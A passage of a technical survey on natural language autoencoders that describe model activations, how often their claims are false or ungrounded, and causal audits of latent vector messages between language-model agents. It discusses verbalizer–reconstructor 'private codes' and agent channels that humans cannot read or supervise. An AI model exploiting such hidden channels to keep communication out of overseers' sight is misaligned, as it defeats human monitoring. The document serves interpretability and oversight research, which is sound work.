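$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always outputting the mean gives an average squared error of 0.40 and the NLA's reconstructions give 0.12, the FVE is $1 - 0.12/0.40 = 0.7$.

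Training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

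The objective compares two vectors and has no term for whether a sentence is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't require the text to be readable either.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the two quoted words. If so, we could delete the remark about bad news, or replace it with a false one about the model estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would stay the same. An intervention could distinguish these versions, for instance by suppressing the state and checking whether the model delivers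 bad news more bluntly.

In practice, the remark about bad news would probably shift the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the remark then improves the score if it moves the vector closer to the target, whether or not the remark is true. They make the same point about the experiment from the first section that swapped "reward" for "penalty" in a description. The edit led the reconstructor to produce a different vector, but only the model's behaviour showed that the vector mattered.

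*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a related argument and tests it. NLA descriptions are not trained to rule anything out, because the loss compares each reconstruction with one activation and never compares a true description with a false one. Denamganaï therefore expects the descriptions to be good for identifying which activation they came from but poor for telling a true claim from a similar false one.

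The test uses a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the test picks the description whose vector is closest in direction to the real activation. It picked the NLA's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It picked the NLA's description over versions with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is compatible with chance (50%).

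As Denamganaï acknowledges, this test makes the strong assumption that the NLA's own description is true. A later test in this section shows that most claims by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA have no support in the text. Many of the rivals may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases no judge could do better than chance. The result is good evidence that the reconstructor barely responds to single claims, but weaker evidence that it can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

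### An NLA trained on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested the argument more directly by changing the warm start. They warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's sincere guesses about what the model was representing. For a second NLA's warm start, they told Claude to work out the important features of each text and then write related statements that were entirely false. The rest of the training was the same.

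| | Sincere warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims on 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly true claims. The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one's claims were about ten times as accurate as the other's. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more accurate and the sincere one much less accurate.

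One likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing a description's final paragraph, which deals with the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it. They also trained an NLA whose warm start contained only final paragraphs, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

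The false statements may also carry information about the text, because Claude made them up in response to it. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about Latin American textiles, a reconstructor can learn to infer from a mention of fishing villages that the text is about textiles.

Another of their experiments supports this idea. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it used up part of each description's 150-token limit without giving the reconstructor any information. False details remained after the same training, which suggests that at least some of them help reconstruction. For example, an invented book title about Korean kings still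 indicates that the text is about Korean history.

Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the documents in the released training recipe, so a larger NLA might depend less on its warm start. Their result still means that a high FVE can't be used as evidence that the claims in a description are true.

### The evidence in favour of NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, before these critiques, but some of their experiments are relevant to the issues raised. They tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers, such as ones about the text or the user. For NLAs trained on three Claude models, performance on these tests improved as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

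They also checked whether the verbalizer's word choices carried hidden information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Denamganaï found the same for the Qwen NLA, where a rewrite that preserved the meaning moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of learned directions, and the two generally agreed.

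These results are consistent with the critiques, because a description can become more useful and less accurate at the same time. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and accuracy on NLAs they trained for three open models. To measure usefulness, they used pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Given the description of one of the two texts, a language model had to identify who lent the book.

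After the warm start, the right description made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the wrong description did. A few hundred training steps later, the ratio was between 3 and 11. The NLAs were conveying more about each particular text, but a combined index of false claims and bad writing also rose over the same training runs, and its correlation with FVE was between 0.78 and 0.96. The index and FVE both change steadily during training, so the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims.

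### How often the claims are wrong

All of these researchers had a language model split descriptions into claims and compare each claim with the source text. Zhang and Turner's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Lek and colleagues report the share of claims that the source text states or entails.

| NLA | Graded by | Claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |
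| Qwen2.5-7B, own training | Zhang and Turner | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | Lek and colleagues | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | Lek and colleagues | 16.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | Lek and colleagues | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | Lek and colleagues | 23.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the source doesn't settle it, while Zhang and Turner told their judge to skip such claims. Larger models seem to do better, but the Opus 4.6 NLA has an FVE of 0.61, while Zhang and Turner's much less accurate NLA has an FVE of 0.70. FVE is therefore a poor guide for choosing between NLAs for different models.

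The groups disagree about how training affects the accuracy of claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, while Zhang and Turner found that accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Lek and colleagues also found more unsupported claims as training went on. The models, training data and judges all differ, so any of these could explain the disagreement. None of the groups found that ordinary NLA training makes claims substantially more accurate, though there was a tiny gain from the false warm start.

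Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that could help a user decide which claims to believe. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the claims. They found three signs:

- *How specific the claim is.* A claim about the theme, such as records of the Joseon dynasty, was more often right than one about a named king or an alleged quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. One description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that the passage did not mention.
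- *Whether the claim recurs.* They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared in the earlier descriptions. Claims that recurred more often were more likely to be true.
- *How much the reconstruction depends on it.* They deleted one claim at a time and measured the increase in error. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to judge a single claim.

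A claim that recurs across descriptions of neighbouring activations is similar to one that recurs across repeated samples, except that each description comes from a different activation. Neighbouring activations have nearly the same preceding text, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten matching descriptions are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Themes also last longer than details, so a recurring claim may be more reliable partly because it is more general.

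Šekrst and Geld argue from the deletion result that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the content of the text, rather than to whether the claim is true. If it responded to truth, a false claim would be equally harmful whether or not it was close to the topic. The observed ordering instead fits a response to closeness, with true claims being the closest. They add that if training penalized false claims, the rate of false claims should fall over time, and it didn't. The data fit this reading well, but an activation could also contain the general topic without the details, in which case a related false claim would be partly right about what the activation encodes.

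Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that all of these rates and signs concern claims about the input text, so the 64% rate for themes can't be used as the confidence in a claim that the model "suspects a test".

### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim removes its topic as well as its specific content. If we delete the mention of a Korean king, the description also loses a clue that the text is about Korea. Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* isolates the specific content by changing it to a false alternative, such as another Korean king. The test works as follows:

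1. Measure the similarity (cosine) between the reconstruction and the real activation.
2. Measure the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. This is the *floor*, the level a reconstruction reaches by chance.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect match becomes 1:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

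4. Flip one claim, reconstruct again and compute the drop in $\tilde r$. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the claim is *grounded*, which here means only that the reconstruction depends on it.

Suppose the floor is 0.50 and the original similarity is 0.92, so $\tilde r$ is 0.84. If flipping a claim lowers the similarity to 0.91, $\tilde r$ becomes 0.82. The drop of 0.02 is below a threshold of 0.05, so the claim counts as ungrounded.

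The edit must change only the claim being tested. If a language model is asked to flip "for elderly users" and also changes a quotation of the text's last word, the score may drop sharply because of the quotation. Dingeto warns that such careless edits can make the share of grounded claims look several times larger than it is, and therefore checks that each edit is valid.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The reconstructions were good, with an average $\tilde r$ of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends on the gist of the description.

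These percentages are lower bounds, because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it detected specific claims at the same rate, the real share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

Most of the missing details were apparently not in the activation. A probe trained on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the gist. The verbalizer therefore had little information about the specifics, but it wrote specific claims anyway. An ideal decoder would have given the gist and left out the details.

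#### Claims that are grounded but false, or true but ungrounded

Grounded claims are not always true, and vice versa. In a small artificial setting, Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the NLA developed *private codes*, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. For instance, a verbalizer might write "red" whenever the object is large, and its reconstructor would learn to decode "red" as "large". The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

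Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The grounded share of the coded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. This test is useful for any NLA, because a human reader doesn't know the pair's private conventions either. Private codes have not appeared in the released NLAs so far, and the paraphrase tests are evidence against their presence. Zhang and Turner's NLA with the false warm start would be an obvious one to test this way.

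Two studies together give an estimate of how many of the released Qwen NLA's claims are true but ungrounded. Lek and colleagues found that 7.4% of its claims had support in the source. If only about 2% of claims are grounded, meaning that the reconstruction noticeably depends on them, then at least 5% are true but ungrounded. The estimate is rough, because the studies selected their claims differently and the flip test misses many grounded claims. But it suggests that an auditor who kept only grounded claims would discard most of the correct ones.

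### Training for fewer false claims

The most obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for grounded claims. Dingeto tried two ways of doing this, and both raised the reward without raising the share of grounded claims in the independent audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Bazzani and Mossing used a language model judge to compare the NLA's claims with the source text, directly rewarding claims that were verifiably true and penalizing those that were verifiably false. After 500 steps of normal training, only 50 steps with this reward substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Even 50 steps made the NLA less sensitive to planted concepts, as the previous section described.

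Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. They point out that the standard objective sometimes doesn't reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, as all four directions did. The reconstructor's best guess and expected error therefore stay the same, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative description.

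In their *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right", so the verbalizer gets credit for that word. The table compares this method with their own runs of the standard one.

| Target model | Method | Claims without support | Share of the text they take up | Writing defects per description |
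|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

On classification questions about the text, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other. False claims therefore fell with little loss of usefulness, though most claims still had no support. Lek and colleagues also warn that differences between their evaluation runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

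Dingeto's own solution is to train the target model instead of the decoder. Small linear classifiers, trained along with the target, force it to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. In the artificial setting, this removed the private codes and made nearly all claims about those facts true. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the NLA's claims about the chosen facts were true 44% to 46% of the time, and almost never in the control. An independent probe could then separate true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82. But the method covers only facts chosen in advance, and an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it.

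A recipe by Bauer and colleagues also improved activation oracles, raising their hallucination score from 68.8% to 84.6% (higher is better). The recipe replaced questions that couldn't be answered from the activations.

#### Teaching a decoder to leave things out

The standard NLA objective does not reward the verbalizer for abstaining. Given an empty description, the reconstructor can do little better than output the mean activation, which gives an FVE near zero. A guess that is right in theme but wrong in detail improves the reconstruction, so it scores higher than an empty description.

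Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones gives the verbalizer a reason to leave out doubtful claims. Suppose a true claim scores 1, a false one scores $-w$ and an omitted one scores 0. Making a claim that is true with probability $p$ then raises the expected score only if $p - w(1-p) > 0$, that is, if $p > w/(1+w)$. With $w = 3$, the verbalizer should make only claims that are more than 75% likely to be true. This is Chow's rule applied to single claims, with the threshold set by the training reward.

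The rule also explains why such a reward could make descriptions vague. "The text discusses something" is almost certain to be true, so it earns nearly the full reward. A better reward would depend on how much each claim rules out. Denamganaï proposes measuring this by $-\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of activations that the claim is true of. A claim true of every activation scores 0, and one true of 1 in 100 scores 4.6. Denamganaï also suggests adding a training term that compares true descriptions with similar false ones, which would directly test whether the NLA can learn to tell them apart.

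### Grading one explanation

A user can already correct some of these faults by hand. Zhang and Turner print a description produced by their NLA with the sincere warm start. The source text explains "Manual Resistance", a way to add to a workout right after using a training machine. It gives the example of a squat machine followed by a manual exercise for the outer thigh, and breaks off mid-word at "exer".

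The description makes at least nine claims. The table compares each one with the source and gives a decision.

| Claim in the description | Source text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It is about resistance training | Correct | Keep |
| It is marketing for training equipment | It names a machine, but mostly gives instructions | Generalize to "it mentions training equipment" |
| It is for elderly or disabled people | Not mentioned | Drop |
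| It combines a seated posture with locomotion | Not mentioned | Drop |
| It is for home fitness routines | It mentions only a "normal fitness routine" | Generalize to "a fitness routine" |
| It contains a sentence that begins "To achieve adequate muscle output" | No such sentence | Drop |
| It combines lower-body and upper-body exercise | Both exercises are for the lower body | Generalize to "it combines two exercises" |
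| It breaks off at "exer" | Correct | Keep |
| The next word is likely to be "exercise" | The source can't settle what the model expects | Test on the model |

The corrected description would read, "A text about resistance training that mentions training equipment and combines two exercises in a fitness routine. It breaks off at 'exer'." This version omits the claim about the next word until someone checks the target model's most likely next tokens, which is easy to do.

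Generalizing a claim that fails the check is often better than dropping it, because false details tend to be related to the truth. The new claim should be the most specific one that passes the check. A vaguer claim, such as "a text about exercise", would be safer but would tell the user less.

A serious limitation of this procedure is that a reader of the source text could have made every surviving claim without the NLA. If the description had said that the model suspected a test, a strict filter would have dropped that claim along with the one about elderly users, because the source supports neither. Lek and colleagues' measure of unsupported claims has the same effect, since it compares claims only with the source text. Denamaganaï notes that giving a transcript monitor access to activations can improve it only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle, so those are the claims an auditor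 most needs to keep.

Users should therefore list claims about the model's reasoning separately and grade them differently. They can start by running the NLA on neighbouring tokens and looking for what the descriptions share. If one mentions a grader, another a benchmark and a third an exam, the claim to test is that the model represents some kind of assessment. Next, they can apply the swapped-activations control from the previous section, using similar transcripts where the claim should be false. A claim that passes both checks is still a hypothesis until an intervention on the target model confirms it.

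## Experiments on messages between agents

The decoders discussed so far read the activations of a single model. When one agent sends vectors to another, researchers can also replace the message before it arrives and see whether the receiving agent behaves differently. This tests whether the message affects the receiver, which decoding alone can't show.

### How agents exchange vectors

Researchers first trained agents to exchange vectors in small cooperative games. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used a game in which two cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. At every step, each car's neural network receives an observation, its own memory and a vector of 64 numbers from the other car. It outputs an action and a new vector to send. Training adjusts the whole system to earn more reward, so nobody decides what the numbers mean.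 The cars might send their exact coordinates at every step, or only signal when they enter and leave the intersection.

Language models already compute informative vectors, so newer systems pass those on instead of learning a protocol from nothing. Most of the eighteen methods that Liu surveys send one of three things:

- *Embeddings.* A model normally picks one token and passes it on. A system called CIPHER instead sends an average of the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by the sender's probability for each, so the receiver also gets the alternatives.
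- *Hidden states.* Interlat sends one vector for every token of a written plan. A small trained adapter rescales these vectors, and the receiver takes them in between two markers in its prompt.
- *Key-value caches.* LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own at every layer. The receiver can then attend to the sender's context as if it had processed that context itself.

Sending vectors instead of text saves time. Du and colleagues compressed Interlat's messages to 8 vectors, which cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.4 or less. Liu also notes that one token can carry only about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold tens of thousands. But these figures measure raw capacity and don't show how much of a message the receiver can use.

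### Meaning as the belief a listener forms

Before anyone can score a translation of such a message, they need to define what the message means. Andreas and colleagues define it as the belief that the message gives a listener about the speaker's situation. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes and $z$ the message. The belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b).$$

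Situations in which the speaker often sends $z$ become more probable. An English phrase gives a listener a belief in the same way, which researchers can estimate from how people use the phrase in the same game. The mismatch between a message $z$ and a phrase $z'$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs, over the situations in which they occur:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\beta(z, X_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z', X_b)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\beta\,\Vert\,\beta') = \sum_{x} \beta(x)\log\frac{\beta(x)}{\beta'(x)}.$$

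The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical, and the best translation is the phrase with the smallest $q$.

Suppose an agent has to tell another which colour it sees, and consider a single situation with two candidate translations.

| | Red | Orange | Other | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief from the agent's message | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Belief from "red" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
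| Belief from "warm" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For "red", the divergence is $0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} = -0.243 + 0.538 + 0.069 = 0.364$. The largest term comes from orange, which the word "red" nearly rules out even though orange has a 30% chance given the message. "Warm" is the better translation because it doesn't claim more than the message supports. Training a decoder on this criterion would penalize the kind of overly specific claim that NLAs often make.

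The belief is more useful than either word because it gives a probability for each competing reading. Since the game records what the speaker saw, a developer could build conformal sets from those probabilities or check their calibration directly.

#### Why not use the most common phrase?

A simpler method is to translate a message as the phrase that people use most often in the same situations. This favors common phrases, whether or not they are informative. If human drivers said "ok" in most situations, the method would translate nearly every message as "ok". The belief criterion avoids this, because a listener learns almost nothing from "ok" about where the car is.

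Andreas and colleagues also show that the criterion can find a rare match. Suppose some human drivers give their position as coordinates and others describe it relative to the intersection. If only the coordinate users' phrases produce exactly the same beliefs as the agent's messages, the criterion chooses those phrases, however few drivers use them.

#### What the guarantee covers

A translation with a small divergence can't cost the listener much reward. Andreas and colleagues prove this for an idealized game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, where the listener takes the best action given its belief. If the divergence is at most $D$, translation lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The argument has three steps:

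1. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.
2. Switching from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by no more than this distance.
3. The translated belief may therefore underrate the best action by $\sqrt{D/2}$ and overrate a worse one by the same amount. The total loss is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

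For "warm", the limit is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.051} \approx 0.32$. Suppose the listener earns 1 for naming the right colour and 0 otherwise. After the original message it would answer "red" and earn 0.6 on average. "Warm" leaves red and orange tied, so the listener might answer "orange" and earn only 0.3 on average, a loss of 0.3 that is close to the largest the guarantee allows. The translation "red" would have caused no loss in this game.

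The phrase that best conveys a belief can thus be a worse guide to action. Andreas and colleagues accept this because they want users to form true beliefs about the agent. A translator designed only to elicit the right action might have to mislead the listener.

#### How well it worked

They tested the method on naming colours, telling apart photographs of birds and playing the driving game. For the driving game, they recorded close to 400 games between pairs of people. One test asked a listener to work out from a translated message which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would be right half the time. They used a simple model of a human listener, which agreed with real people on 77% of driving judgments. The table gives the driving results.

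| Translation method | Simulated human reads the agent's messages | Agent reads human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase or message | 50% | 50% |
| Most common | 45% | 45% |
| Belief matching | 57% | 61% |
| No translation needed (shared language) | 77% | 85% |

Belief matching was the best method here and in both of the other tasks, but 57% is only a little better than guessing. When the researchers replayed human games with translated messages, belief matching earned an average reward of 1.54, compared with 1.49 for the most common message and 1.93 for two agents with a shared protocol. The criterion precisely defines a good translation, but doesn't ensure that one exists or that the available data are enough to find it.

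### Swapping the message

The belief criterion describes what a listener could infer from a message. To find out what a receiver actually uses, researchers replace the message and keep everything else the same.

Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by replacing or removing the message sent to the receiver. With Qwen2.5-7B on familiar tasks, the receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message, 61.4% with a message from another task and 62.1% with none, so it apparently used the content. On unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded 65.4% of the time with the right message, 64.9% with random noise that had matching statistics and 62.2% with no message. Most of the small gain over no message therefore didn't depend on what the sender had computed.

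Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, made such replacements the centre of an audit of LatentMAS, published in July 2026. They gave the receiver one of four messages for each problem:

- no message;
- the sender's message for that problem;
- the sender's message for another problem of similar length from the same benchmark;
- a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation.

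The first two columns of results below show how much accuracy changes, compared with no message, when the receiver gets the sender's message and when it gets a message from another problem. The last column is the difference between these two changes, which is the gain from having the right content. All figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Sender's message | Another problem's message | Gain from the right content |
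|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

Overall accuracy does not separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B kept more than half of its 15-point gain when the message belonged to a different problem. On GSM8K, the same model seemed to gain nothing from communication because the benefit of the right content roughly offset the harm of receiving a message.

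The right content clearly helped in two of the six settings, both with Qwen3-4B. Each setting had only 40 to 100 problems, so there may be gains of several points in the others. The audit measures average accuracy, so it can't show how often the receiver used the content.

Useful content doesn't always require a second agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did no better with the sender's message than with one it generated itself. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10 points better with the sender's message, although the interval runs from 2.5 to 20 points.

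#### When the receiver needs the message

The receiver can solve many benchmark problems without a message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) therefore adds a task that requires one. The sender gets four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", in which the names and signal words are new random strings each time. The receiver gets one of the signal words and has to choose which of the four names keeps it.

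With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver was right every time. When the sender's four lines didn't contain the answer, accuracy was 23% to 25%, about chance. When the receiver got a cache from another example, accuracy was only 11% to 12%, and 64% of its answers matched the correct option for that other example, which shows that the receiver used the content even when it was wrong for its question.

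On ordinary benchmarks, the same swap made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7% of GSM8K problems both with the right cache and with a wrong one. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the researchers bounded the effect of swapping within 2.8 points, the gain that LatentMAS reports over text. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another example's cache lowered it by only 0.4. An auditor who compared the real message only with a blank one would have wrongly concluded that its content mattered a great deal.

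For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found that the right content added 1.5 points, while Zhang and Emu reported 5.2. The smaller figure is probably more accurate because it comes from 500 problems, each run five times.

They also ran the random-string task on two other systems. KVComm, which sends the cache from about 30% of the layers, gave 31% to 33% accuracy with the right message and 22% to 23% with a wrong one. C2C, which uses a trained component to convert one model's cache for a different model, gave about 23% with either message. Some latent channels, at least in their released versions, may therefore pass on little or none of their sender's content.

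In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect on natural questions by giving each of two agents one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The agents were diffusion language models, which revise a whole answer repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the sender's message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message from another question.

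### Why a correct reading may not matter

Research on learned communication distinguishes *positive signalling*, where the message depends on the sender's state, from *positive listening*, where the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. A decoder's accuracy is evidence only of positive signalling. Zhang and Emu define a measure of signalling based on whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer is correct, but they report no result for it.

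Interlat's training shows that a receiver can learn to ignore informative messages. Du and colleagues normally train the receiver to respond differently to right and wrong messages. Without this part of the training, it relied on the task description instead, and its success rate fell from 70.5% to 58.8%. The sender was the same in both cases and sent the same vectors, so a decoder that read only those vectors would have given identical reports, equally accurate about the sender, whether or not the receiver used them.

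A receiver may also ignore a message because it could already answer the question, as on most of the ordinary benchmarks, or the message may come too late. In another task by Gazzaev and colleagues, one agent has the number of the slot to look up, out of ten, and the other has the table of codes. The agents always succeeded with repeated exchanges, but only 10.8% of the time with a single exchange just before the final answer. Even if a decoder correctly read the slot number from that late message, the agent with the table would have had no chance to reply.

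A report on a message therefore needs separate confidences for what the message contains and for whether the receiver will act on it. If a decoder reads "slot 7" with 90% confidence, that figure covers only the content. A researcher could estimate how often the receiver acts on such content by changing the fact on the sender's side and counting how often the receiver's answer changes to match. Gazzaev and colleagues did this with a small diffusion model on a lookup task, and the answer changed to the new fact in 72.9% of cases. They didn't need to translate any vectors to measure this.

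### What carries over from single-model decoders

The definitions of calibration and coverage apply unchanged to latent messages, and the controls need only small adjustments. Experimenters can swap messages instead of activations, and they can plant a signal by changing a fact on the sender's side. But latent messages also raise problems that mostly don't arise with single-model decoders.

One problem is that a message passes between two models' representations. A decoder can read Interlat's vectors before or after the adapter, and the two readings may differ. If the adapter discards a detail, a decoder placed before it could correctly report something that never reaches the receiver. Liu warns that two models' vectors can have the same number of entries without representing the same things. Caches add another problem because they hold keys and values for every layer, while activation oracles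 and NLAs are trained on the residual stream.

When Du and colleagues trained a Llama receiver on vectors from Qwen, a different model family, it succeeded on 71.0% of familiar tasks, about as often as with vectors from its own family. But their main results don't include a swapped-message test for this pair, so it isn't clear how much of that success came from the messages' content.

The protocol can also change with training. Du and colleagues found that Interlat's receiver treated right and wrong messages alike for roughly the first 2,000 training steps, then quickly began to distinguish them. Compressing the messages requires training the sender further, which changes the vectors it sends. Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each task and found that reusing one on a different task without retraining gave no detectable benefit. A decoder calibrated on one version of a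 protocol may therefore be badly calibrated on the next, even if both agents still perform well.

Finally, there may be no human text to compare with a message. Andreas and colleagues could collect phrases from people, who can play the driving game. People don't normally solve a problem by exchanging summaries of a cache, so nobody can collect such phrases for LatentMAS. Interlat's uncompressed messages are an exception, because the sender writes a plan in words while the system records the sender's hidden states. A developer can save the plan and compare it with a decoder's reading, although the vectors may contain more than the words. Compressed messages have no such plan, because the sender generates the vectors directly.

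Liu suggests sending a short text along with the vectors when people need to supervise the exchange. The text would help only if someone could check that it matched the vectors, which matters most when the sender might be hostile.

Researchers have examined latent messages mainly by plotting them. Du and colleagues found that Interlat's messages cluster by task. *HyLaT* (2026), whose agents exchange both text and vectors, reports similar clusters by dataset. These plots show that messages carry information about the kind of task, but they don't show what an individual message means. *HyLaT* also finds that agents attend strongly to each other's vectors, but cautions that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

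As of October 2026, searches of arXiv turn up no study that measures the calibration of a decoder on latent messages. The random-string task from Cheng and colleagues would be a good first test. A decoder could read the sender's cache and answer which of four names keeps a given signal word, and a forced choice would give a probability for each name. Each example has new random strings, so one pair of models could provide thousands of separate secrets, whereas the secret-word task needs a new fine-tuned model for each word. The version without the answer in the sender's lines would test abstention, because a well-calibrated decoder should give each name about 25%. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on other pairs of models, and on the same pair after further training, to find out whether the calibration holds.

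## Detecting distribution drift before a reading is trusted

Further training can change the vectors that agents exchange, so a decoder calibrated on the old vectors may be wrong about the new ones. Single-model decoders have the same problem when an auditor applies them to a new kind of text, another layer or another version of the target model. Drift can make a decoder less accurate, or leave its accuracy intact but make its confidence scores misleading. An auditor would want to detect either problem before acting on a reading.

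### How the inputs change

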